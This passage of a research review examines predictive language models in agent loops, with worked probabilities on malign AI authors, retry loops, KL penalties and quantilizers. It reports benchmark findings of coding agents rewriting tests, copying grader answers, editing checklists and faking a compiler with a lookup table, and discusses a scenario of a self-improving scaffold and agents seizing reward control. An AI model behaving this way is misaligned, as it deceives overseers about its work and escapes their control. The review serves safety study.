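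The descriptions did change how the models responded. Hu and colleagues found that a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of manipulative requests that the models refused in one test from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. They suggest that a persona brings out what a model learned after pretraining about style, format and refusals, and may interfere with recalling facts from pretraining. Two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got better at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, whether or not it suited the question, perhaps only because the prompt was longer.

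Decision Transformer responds much better to requests for high-quality output because every record in its training data included its true total reward. Few texts on the web come with an accurate rating of their quality, so a language model's training links claims of expertise to correct answers much less strongly. A base model might respond to such claims more than the assistants in these tests, which developers had already trained to answer well without being assigned a persona.

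### Who would have written this?

A prompt that gives strong evidence of quality, and not just a claim of it, raises the question of who the author is. Suppose 1 per cent of authors are AIs, and that a text is brilliant with probability 10⁻³ if an AI wrote it and 10⁻⁶ if a person did. Then

p(AI | brilliant) = (0.01 × 10⁻³) / (0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.91

Therefore, 91 per cent of the time, a predictor shown the opening of a brilliant text should continue it as an AI would, with whatever goals it expects that AI to have, even though the request never mentioned AI.

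The central worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a predictor asked for exceptional work may predict what an AI would produce. The paper uses chess as an example. Exceptional people would have played an exceptionally strong game in 1990, but by 2022 the players would almost certainly have been programs. The same should happen in other fields as AI improves, and the growing amount of AI text online also makes AI authorship more likely to begin with. After writing a bland article on the future of AI, a GPT-3.5 model added that "an AI writer" had written it.

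Some of the AIs a model predicts might be malign. Suppose someone asks for a complete solution to AI alignment dated one year from now. Honest researchers are very unlikely to produce one so soon, so the model may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the text to manipulate its readers. This is dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, because a person or human-level model trying to write what a malign superintelligence would write is a poor source of advice.

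The paper also argues that requests become unsafe when the requested text is too improbable, because a malign superintelligence that already existed could fake whatever evidence the user puts in the prompt. Suppose the model gives such an AI a probability of 1 in 100,000 and assumes that the AI would certainly produce the requested text. If honest authors would produce that text with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the model would attribute it to the AI with a probability of about 1 per cent. If they would produce it with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the model would attribute it to the AI with a probability of about 99 per cent.

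This result depends mostly on the assumption that the AI would certainly produce this text. To do so, the AI would have to want to fool this particular reader and guess what the reader would ask for, much as Christiano's simulated scientists had to guess which record to imitate. If the AI would produce the text only one time in 1,000, the malign share in the harder request drops from 99 to about 9 per cent. The paper accepts that the floor falls with this probability, and nobody knows what probability a real model would assign.

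### Keeping the prediction on human authors

Several of the paper's remedies change the world in which the model places the author. The prompt could describe a war or disaster that destroyed the computer chip factories but left enough researchers alive to work for years without anyone building a powerful AI. This makes a future AI author less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists. Developers could go further and train the model only on data from before powerful AI was likely, though it would then lack everything people have learned since. A prompt could also describe a world in which everyone builds AI by some safer method, but the user has to know of such a method.

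Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach a model that nothing it predicts comes from an AI. The removal would have to be thorough, because any AI text left in would be evidence to the contrary. The paper's more serious objection is that a malign AI could get people to write what it wants.

Users could also avoid making one wildly improbable request by splitting a hard problem into parts that people could plausibly solve and asking for each part separately. Feeding the answers back in as a new prompt would undo the benefit, because a year of research that appears overnight is strong evidence that an AI wrote it. Asking many times also gives the model many chances to predict a malign author, unless it is already sure whether such authors exist.

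The most practical suggestion is to list increasingly improbable conditions, test how much each one improves the answers, and stop when the improvement stops. A request beyond the model's ability makes it more likely to predict text by an AI author, without improving the answer. This also fits the findings on luck, where moderate targets helped and extreme ones hurt. The paper concludes that none of its methods can safely get a model to do what no conceivable group of humans could do.

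For outputs that a program can check, such as formal proofs, the author's motives matter much less. The paper sets this option aside because people can't formally check most of what they want from AI, and the text could still influence anyone who reads it.

### Doubts about the argument

The paper describes a predictor that works backwards from the prompt to the states of the world that probably produced it. When the paper first appeared online, one reader called this an extremely strong assumption and did not expect it to be true. A co-author replied that it was only a way of thinking about predictors, and that a real model probably contains no such procedure. But the argument about malign authors depends on models behaving roughly as if they contained one, at least for improbable prompts. The weak results of naming an expert in the prompt suggest that today's assistants often don't behave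 this way.

The paper also raises a related difficulty, that a model given a very unlikely text may treat it as a prompt rather than a real document. Its output then depends less on who probably wrote the text than on what the person prompting it probably wants. Developers have a commercial reason to train models to treat prompts as requests, and most assistants already do so.

In response to the story about Clippy, Cohen and Hutter argue that a model won't infer a superintelligent author unless someone sets up such a story. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but asking for work far beyond human ability comes close to doing that.

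The premise has also changed since January 2023. Language models now write a good deal of the text online, and if 30 per cent of authors are AIs, there is a 99.8 per cent probability that an AI wrote the brilliant text in the example. AI systems also make real discoveries, such as AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres. An AI is therefore the natural guess for the author of a brilliant mathematical result, but that guess is less alarming than it was, because people directed AlphaEvolve and published what it found. If tools like it raise the probability of a requested result from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the probability of the malign explanation in the earlier example falls from 99 to 1 per cent.

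### Predictions that affect the outcome

A prediction can come true because people act on it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model that forecasts a fall in share prices, causing its users to sell and prices to fall. A forecast that is still accurate after people react to it is called a fixed point, and there may be several. If the model can choose among them, the most accurate one may not be the one people would want.

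Suppose that when a model announces a 90 per cent chance that a bank will survive, the bank survives 90 per cent of the time. If the model announces a 99.9 per cent chance of collapse, customers withdraw their money and the bank collapses 99.9 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average log loss is 0.33 nats for the first and 0.008 for the second. A model that chose its forecast for accuracy would therefore announce the collapse and so cause it. The paper notes that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so highly predictable worlds are often bad.

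Log loss on a fixed body of text doesn't teach a model to choose among self-fulfilling predictions (fixed points), because nothing the model predicts can change the text. But it doesn't teach the model to ignore its own influence either, and the paper concludes that training leaves open which way a model will generalize. Ignoring that influence is safer, and it seems more likely for a model that learned only from old documents, since choosing among fixed points takes extra reasoning that never lowered its loss. This argument is weaker for models that learn from text written in response to their close predecessors, as the latest ones do.

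In the paper's most careful remedy, people commit in advance to ignore the forecast if a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the model what would happen in that case. Nobody would read the forecast then, so it couldn't influence the outcome. This works only if the model treats the number as truly random, and other AI systems might still guess what the forecast would have been and act on it. The paper therefore favors asking about worlds with no powerful AI at all, though it is hard to get a model trained on the text of 2026 to treat such a world as real.

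## Running a predictor in an agent loop

A person usually reads a model's answer before it has any effect, but in an agent loop, software carries out what the model writes, adds the result to the model's text and prompts the model for the next step. This software, called a scaffold, is ordinary code that gives the model a goal, tools, memory and repeated turns. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same parts in its review of existing agents, and notes that most agents use a model already trained to follow instructions.

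*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models in a very simple scaffold. A program gives the model a written task and a folder of files. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and shows the model the output. This repeats until the model finishes or 15 minutes have passed.

### What each part adds

A goal stated in a prompt works like any other condition, by making the model more likely to write what someone pursuing that goal would write. It doesn't add a step that compares outputs or discards any. The wording still matters, because "pass all the tests" suggests a slightly different author from "fix the bug".

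A written plan makes an agent's later steps depend on one another. Suppose a harmful scheme takes ten steps, and the model makes the harmful move at each step one time in ten. If the steps were independent, the model would complete the scheme once in ten billion runs. Now suppose the model writes a plan first, proposes the scheme one time in 1,000 and then follows its plan at each step 90 per cent of the time. It would complete the scheme about once in 2,900 runs, although the program still draws every token by plain sampling.

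Cohen and Hutter answered the rational-subroutine argument by saying that a plan inside a predictor has no effect unless something carries it out. An agent scaffold can carry it out, because it runs any correctly formatted command regardless of which process inside the model produced it. Their answer therefore holds for a predictor that only outputs text, but not for one that can, for example, send email.

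Observations give the model information that its training data could not contain, including shortcuts. One of Thaman's tasks was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 listed the files in the folder, saw an index that belonged to the grading software and copied the answers from it in two commands. It could hardly have proposed this before seeing the file.

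An agent with memory keeps its earlier attempts and their results in the text that the model continues. It can therefore adapt to a score during a single job, as Laskin and colleagues' network could, whether or not the score is sound.

### Retrying until a check passes

The last part, the retry, needs only a line of code that tells the scaffold to try again until the tests pass. Suppose that on each attempt a model solves a programming task 1 per cent of the time, passes by altering the test 2 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. If the attempts are independent, these are the results:

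| Attempts allowed | Task solved | Test altered | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% |
| 50 | 26.1% | 52.1% | 21.8% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

With no limit, the loop delivers an altered test two times in three, from a model that alters the test only one time in 50. The model's odds have not changed. The loop throws away the failures, which were 97 per cent of the attempts and did no harm. If s is the chance of solving the task and a is the chance of altering the test, the share of altered tests among the passes is

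a / (a + s)

This is the same as conditioning on a pass. A pass has a probability of 0.03, so the amplification cap is 1/0.03, or about 33. The altered test reaches that cap exactly.

The formula also shows that retrying is fairly safe when the model is much more likely to solve the task than to alter the test. A model that solves the task in half its attempts and alters the test in 2 per cent of them ends with an altered test in about 4 per cent of cases. People are most tempted to leave a loop running overnight on hard tasks, but if the model solves the task only once in 1,000 attempts and still alters the test in 2 per cent of them, the figure rises to 95 per cent.

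Memory can make this better or worse. Suppose the chance of solving the task stays at 1 per cent per attempt, while the chance of altering the test starts at 2 per cent and doubles after every failure, because the model's context fills with honest attempts that didn't work. The loop then ends within seven attempts, and about 95 per cent of the time it ends with an altered test. If the model also learns from its failures, so that its chance of solving the task doubles too, the odds stay at two to one in favour of altering the test.

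Two changes to the loop help. One is for the scaffold to restore the original tests before each check, so that altering them no longer counts as a pass. The model then takes 100 attempts on average to solve the task. The other is to let the model give up. If it gives up on 10 per cent of attempts, and solves the task and alters the test at the same rates as before, the loop ends with no answer 77 per cent of the time, an altered test 15 per cent of the time and a solution 8 per cent of the time.

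### A predictor that writes its own scaffold

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, tells a story in which the model writes the scaffold. A developer has tuned a text predictor to give helpful answers. It has no wants and no memory between queries, and each output token involves no more thinking than a person could do in about ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program. The program queries a language model for a list of ideas and then for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

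The developer doesn't run the program, but the essay describes what might have happened. It might have crashed or placed a lot of orders. Or one of the many copies of the model might have inferred from its prompt that it was part of a badly coordinated effort, and suggested telling later copies how much time was left, which would require its code to rebuild the program above it. In this scenario, later copies make further improvements, and one branch starts recording its results in a database, finds that it is better organised than the others and shuts them down. The essay says this system "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model".

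The essay concludes that people worry too much about whether a model is an agent. It argues that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because very good answers to broad questions make dangerous things easy to reach. An agent only puts that danger into effect, and a few crude scripts can serve as the agent. In the comments, the author notes that a dog is an agent with its own goals but isn't dangerous for that reason.

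One reader objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. The equipment needed to measure a piece of wood to the nearest atom might be dangerous, but the measurement is only a number on paper. The author replied that such a question allows only a narrow range of answers, and that problems arise when the range is broad. A request for the shortest program that would obtain the measurement, for example, could have a dangerous answer. This reply seems fair, and it usefully narrows the claim. On this view, the danger depends on how much freedom the request leaves, and a request to get as many paperclips as possible leaves a great deal.

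Another commenter rejected the separation between working out a good plan and being an agent that carries it out, arguing that people have to think while they act and that it is misleading to picture all the planning coming first. The author replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time, but that thinking of a good next action is still different from taking it. Today's scaffolds support this distinction, since the model proposes each command and separate software runs it, but the commenter also has a point, because much of an agent's ability lies in how it responds to each result.

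A third objection was that a model with no concept of itself would have no reason to notice that it was part of a larger system. The author replied that the prompt could include this information. A model that continues a description of an agent has to predict what that agent would do next, whether or not it treats the description as true. Someone else called "general optimality" a fake concept because no program can compress every possible book. The reply was that this is irrelevant in a world with regularities.

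The comments pay less attention to the argument's weakest step. A pure predictor gives likely answers, but the essay needs an extremely good one. The essay acknowledges that nothing in training optimized the model for answers so much better than those it learned from, and calls it a coincidence that building a self-improving agent is useful here. The first script also runs every idea without scoring any of them. Strong selection begins only when one branch starts to measure the others and shut them down. Before that, the system relies on having many branches. If each of 1,000 branches has a 1 in 500 chance of starting the process, at least one will do so about 86 per cent of the time.

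The developer's refusal to run the program is now the least realistic part of the scenario. One commenter joked that bored programmers would soon connect GPT-3 to a command line. The author thought GPT-3 was too weak for this to matter, and the commenter answered that someone could well build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button. Coding agents now routinely run the code they write.

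### Learning to game a score within one job

A loop can also optimize through feedback, as in the essay-editing experiment. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by a different team led by Alexander Pan, reports another example, described by the Pan and colleagues who ran the essay experiment. A model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, in a test with simulated people, and the tweets became more toxic.

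In-context reward hacking is when a model raises a score in unintended ways while it works, with no change to its weights. The tweets and the essays differ slightly in how this happened. Engagement with the tweets did rise, and the harm was to something the score didn't measure. The essays got higher scores, but people who judged them by the same criteria found them no better.

Feedback can also change a model's whole approach to a task. In one test from *Honesty to Subterfuge*, the model can score highly only by editing a checklist to show research tasks as finished when it never did them. After a low score, the model sees its reward, is prompted to reflect on how to do better, and tries again with everything so far still in its context. GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of runs with feedback. Stronger models almost never edited it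 in single attempts, but did so in up to 97 per cent of runs with feedback.

Retries alone can't account for this. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts suggests a rate of at most about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, reaching 2 per cent would take nearly 70 independent attempts, and the runs allowed about ten. So most of the effect came from the reward and the model's reflections on it. However, the test leaves the model no honest way to score well, so the 97 per cent measures how readily a model finds the only route to a reward after being told it has failed. None of the models edited their own reward function, the most extreme act in the series of tests.

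The effects of running a model in a loop can also carry over into training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at the easier tests. Models trained on attempts from runs with feedback edited their reward function in a few cases in two of three repetitions of the experiment, while models trained on single attempts never did in any repetition.

### Coding agents that game their tests

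Agent loops are most common in programming, where the tests are the proxy score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to count by changing the tests for 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 contest problems to contradict the written instructions. The researchers told the agents that the instructions came first and that they must not modify the tests. An honest solution always fails these tests, so every pass involves cheating.

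GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks in which one test expected a wrong value, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the contest problems in which one test expected a wrong value. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others created an object that counted as equal to anything the test compared it with, or wrote code that counted the test's calls and gave a different answer the second time.

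Retrying raised the cheating rate less than the earlier arithmetic would suggest. When the scaffold allowed up to ten submissions and reported which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. Ten independent attempts at 33 per cent each would have produced at least one cheat 98 per cent of the time. An agent that handles a task honestly once will mostly do so again, so the 2 per cent in the retry example is a fair model only if the differences between attempts are due to chance. The 33 per cent already includes some looping, because agents with full access to the tests could run them before submitting.

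Instructions had a much larger effect. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one, which told it to stop and point out flawed tests. Letting agents stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

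*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an outer loop searches over the work of coding agents. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The outer loop has an agent produce a version of the program, scores it on the visible tests and selects which version to develop next.

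On the task of writing a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, one search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" just looked up answers in this table, so it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. One such version was enough to replace the real compiler, because the outer loop kept whatever scored highest.

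Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but most of it came from programs whose parts worked separately and failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its features couldn't share information. A rushed or less able programmer might have written the same program without thinking about the tests, so the gap measures incomplete work as well as gaming. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Making the visible tests more demanding reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

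Agents can exploit shortcuts in the data as well as in the tests. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents built prediction programs, checked them against a public score and kept improving them until time ran out. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up part of the answer. The agents were free to ignore such shortcuts, and two of the three tasks had a real pattern to learn, but two AI judges classed 57 per cent of the final programs as reward hacking, with rates from 21 to 76 per cent for different agents. A warning against such methods lowered the average from 60 to 54 per cent. For six of the seven agents, most runs with clear cheating showed that the agent had recognised the problem.

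### How much comes from the loop, and how much from earlier training?

All of these agents had extensive further training before they were run in a loop. Training sets both chances in the formula a / (a + s), and the loop determines what happens to the failures, so a high rate of altered tests could come from either the training or the loop.

Thaman's comparison is the most useful because two of its models share an architecture and pretraining and ran in the same scaffold, with no automatic retries. DeepSeek-V3's later training was mostly supervised, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model used an exploit, such as reading the grader's files or inventing results. The harder versions have more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts.

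| Model | Ordinary tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The loop was the same for both DeepSeek models, so the difference between them must come from their further training. That training differed in more than reinforcement learning, and Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate suggests that other parts of training can suppress this behaviour, at least on easier tasks. Every model in the study used exploits more often on the harder versions, as the formula predicts when s falls. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. Honest success was impossible in their tasks, so extra difficulty may mostly have made it harder to work out a cheat.

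Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of reward more directly by comparing one model before and after further training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on the impossible contest problems, which were not part of that training, rose from 3 to 38 per cent. They also trained versions of the model to follow principles that included never gaming an evaluation, but those versions still learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

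Reward alone doesn't always have this effect. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models the Countdown number game as two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or rewriting the test. When reinforcement learning rewarded any pass, only two of the eight learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game.

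Khalifa and colleagues then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger model, before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, and about 1.2 per cent of these were cheats. The models still almost never cheated after this stage, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a cheating rate of 96 per cent. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, never did. The few cheats in the examples introduced the behaviour, which reinforcement learning then made common. Those cheats were included because the examples were selected by outcome, as attempts are in the retry loop. A developer who trained a model on the passing attempts in the retry example would show it two altered tests for every real solution.

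The choice of scaffold seems to matter less than the choice of model. Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their makers' own coding tools to a shared one. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 4.7 points and Claude's fell by 4.2, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Both scaffolds were agent loops, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of using a loop at all. Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more in scaffolds with more tools, and they suspect this is because developers train models mostly in such scaffolds. If so, the effects of loop and training can't simply be added together.

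No published experiment appears to have run a base model and its further-trained versions in the same scaffold. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares many models in one scaffold, but all of them had further training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning produces reward hacking. It uses two older models, deliberately chosen from before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became standard, but both had already been trained to follow instructions.

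Such an experiment would have to count solutions as well as altered tests. A base model might solve a task 0.1 per cent of the time and alter the test 0.2 per cent of the time, while its further-trained version solves it 40 per cent of the time and alters the test 10 per cent of the time. In a single attempt, the trained model is 50 times as likely to alter the test. If the scaffold retries until the test passes, the trained model ends with an altered test 20 per cent of the time and the base model 67 per cent.

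## How well staying close to the base model protects

In the Countdown experiments, reinforcement learning turned a handful of copied cheats into frequent cheating. Developers commonly try to limit such effects by keeping the trained model close to its base model. They hope that if the base model almost never does something terrible, a model close to it will almost never do it either. Whether this works depends on how developers measure closeness and how faithfully the base model copies the people it learned from.

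### Penalties and quantilizers

The usual method subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximizes

average score under q − β × KL(q‖p)

where p is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q gives each output x a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(score(x) / β)

Soft best-of-n applies the same exponential weights only to the n answers it has drawn, whereas here they apply to everything the base model could write. In the example of the 1,000 plans, the proxy scores are spread between 0 and 10, except that the harmful plan mistakenly gets 12. The probability of the harmful plan is 1.4 per cent with β = 2, 7 per cent with β = 1, and 52 per cent with β = 0.5, even though the KL divergence from the base model at β = 0.5 is only 3.9 nats.

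A quantilizer ranks the base model's possible outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to the base model's own probabilities. This directly caps amplification at 1/f. With f = 0.1, it chooses among the best 100 plans, so it picks the harmful one 1 per cent of the time.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper as a compromise between copying people and maximizing a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that sampling from the top-scoring 10 per cent of the base distribution causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the whole distribution, whatever the unknown harms are. No other method with this guarantee reaches a higher average score. If all the harm came from a single output, the guarantee would forbid making that output more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Since any output could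 be the harmful one, the limit applies to all of them, and a method gets the highest average score by raising the top-scoring outputs to the limit and dropping the rest.

Best-of-n also has a cap, equal to n, but a quantilizer with the same cap concentrates more strongly on high scores. A program could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 answers and returning one of the top ten at random, which makes f about one in 1,000. This takes a lot of computing for one answer, which may be one reason developers prefer to train a model with a KL penalty and then sample from it once.

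### What a KL limit allows

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare event becomes common. Suppose the base model gives some event a probability of ε, the trained model gives it a probability of a, and the limit is b nats. Sorting all outputs into those with the event and those without it gives

b ≥ a × log(a/ε) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − ε)) ≥ a × log(1/ε) − log 2

The second step works because the terms in log a and log(1 − a) can lower the total by at most log 2. Rearranging gives

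a ≤ (b + log 2) / log(1/ε)

For b = 10 and ε = one in a million, this is 10.69 / 13.82, or about 77 per cent. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 76 per cent, which a model can reach while staying within the limit. The table compares this with the figure for a quantilizer that has the same KL divergence, for an event with a base probability of one in a million.

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability under a KL limit | Highest probability under a quantilizer |
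|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

A KL limit protects only slightly better against rarer events, because only the logarithm of an event's probability matters. If the base model does something once in a billion times, a limit of 10 nats still allows it 52 per cent of the time, while the quantilizer allows it about once in 45,000 times.

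These figures are what the limit permits. Training makes a rare event more likely only if the event scores well or tends to occur with something that does. But the limit is meant to protect against faulty scores, and a faulty score is what would make a terrible event score well.

A tighter limit leaves training little room to raise scores. To keep an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model below one in 1,000 after training, the KL limit would have to be about 0.006 nats. If the scores of the base model's outputs follow a bell curve, training could then raise the average score by only 0.11 standard deviations. A quantilizer with f = 0.001 gives the same protection against the event and raises the average by 3.4 standard deviations.

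KL divergence still has two advantages. It is easy to estimate, since a developer can sample outputs from the trained model and average the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. The largest amplification is much harder to find, because it may belong to an output that no sample contains. A finite KL divergence also rules out any output to which the base model gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that another common measure, total variation distance, is worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the flawed score, even if the base model is a perfect copy of someone trustworthy.

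### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

A quantilizer multiplies any risks its base model already has, so people have to choose the base distribution well. MIRI lists this requirement among the method's main weaknesses.

Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. A quantilizer that chooses each of two actions from the top tenth can make a pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base model. Selection at every reasoning step multiplies the caps in the same way. In one thought experiment from the early discussion of the method, a program buys or sells one share every minute, each with a base probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as software. A quantilizer with f = 0.5 at most doubles the probability of any single trade, but over a million trades it could write any program, including a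 dangerous AI. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence would avoid this, but it would require a program that can score and compare whole sequences, which is hard when the outside world responds to each step.

One critic argued for abandoning quantilizers because a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies it can write in log₂(1/f) bits, or about ten bits when f = 0.001. The equivalence seems right, but ten bits are enough to specify a dangerous strategy only if the base model already gives it a fairly high probability, because likely strategies are the ones with short descriptions. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the choice of base model.

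Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overrates the demonstrators' own actions. If the proxy never underrates anything, then

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/f

In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose again that the harmful plan has a true value of −100. The proxy overrates it by 112 and demonstrators pick it once in 1,000 times, so k is 0.112. A quantilizer that uses the top 15 per cent has an average proxy score of 9.28. Subtracting 0.112/0.15, or 0.75, gives its actual average true value, 8.53, because all the overrating lies in that top 15 per cent. Best-of-9 gets 8.0, and the best possible KL penalty gets 6.7.

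The guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate actions by any amount. Suppose half of what the demonstrators do has a hidden harm of 50 and the other half a hidden benefit of 50. These effects cancel out on average, so k is zero and the demonstrations look safe. But the top tenth by proxy score might come entirely from the harmful half, so only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three small tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with the score as the proxy. The designers didn't want the player to score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning got a high proxy score and poor true performance every time.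 The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned over and fell.

Carey built quantilizers by training imitators on only the top-scoring human runs, and they beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks. The strictest one clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, where it learned from about the best 38 of 3,835 runs, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey notes that these systems only approximate a true quantilizer, since they learn from a limited number of recorded runs, and the top fraction of 380 pinball games is little data to imitate.

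### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

The base model is an imperfect copy of the behaviour people trust, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that this matters a great deal. Two of its four authors, Cohen and Hutter, also think pure imitators are probably safe. These views are consistent because an imitator's small errors do little harm when a program samples from it, but reinforcement learning can search for them.

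Predictive training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, but this objective barely penalizes the imitator for giving a little probability to things the demonstrator never does. Later training keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but even together these two constraints don't limit KL(agent‖demonstrator).

Suppose the demonstrator would never delete the backups and the imitator gives that act a probability of one in a million. The error adds only a millionth of a nat to the imitator's loss. An agent whose KL divergence from the imitator is limited to 10 nats can delete the backups 76 per cent of the time, although its KL divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. A quantilizer has the same flaw in a milder form, since its cap is also set relative to the imitator's probabilities. With f = 0.1 it would delete the backups at most once in 100,000 times.

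### How a careful imitator leaves an opening

One might hope that a better imitator would close this gap. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one, which uses the universal prior from Christiano's demon argument, where each extra bit halves a program's starting weight. Their Theorem 1 concerns what happens after an event E that has never occurred before. From then on, some policy that scores almost as high as possible is also close to the imitator:

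KL(agent‖imitator) < (K(U) + K(E) + K(r) + d) × log 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the score that the agent maximizes, and r is a number that combines the target score with the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant d is small. (The paper divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser limit.) The proof goes like this:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers possible.
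2. Write a second version that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for actions that score highly.
3. The second version needs extra code to recognize E, compute the score and run the search. Call the extra length Δ bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Until E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
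5. When E does happen, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that switch to maximizing the score.
6. An agent that makes the same switch raises the probability of its behaviour at most 2^Δ times, which costs at most Δ × log 2 nats.

If Δ were 30 bits, the switch would use about 21 nats of the agent's allowance, and only once, however long the agent goes on maximizing afterwards. The agent can also imitate faithfully until E occurs, which uses none of the allowance and leaves all of it for that moment.

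All of this holds even if the demonstrators never did anything like what the agent does after E, because the imitator has only seen them before E and can't be sure. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can get the highest possible reward only by taking control of the process that assigns it. There, nearly maximal scores are a sign of disaster, and the KL limit has to prevent them.

More data strengthens the protection very slowly, because the limit depends on the data only through E. As the record grows, simple events are more likely to have happened already, so the simplest new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "T steps have passed". Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, have very short descriptions, so there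 is always a future value of T that is simple to describe.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the next simple milestone may lie far beyond any agent's lifetime. Its practical importance depends on whether simple, unprecedented events happen soon, which the proof doesn't establish. For evidence that they do, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison seems fair for an agent working in the open world but poor for a model that answers school mathematics problems.

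### A teacher who learned to say nothing

No one can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time. Mixtral wrote a student's part in a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's. A small classifier rated how positive the sentiment of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

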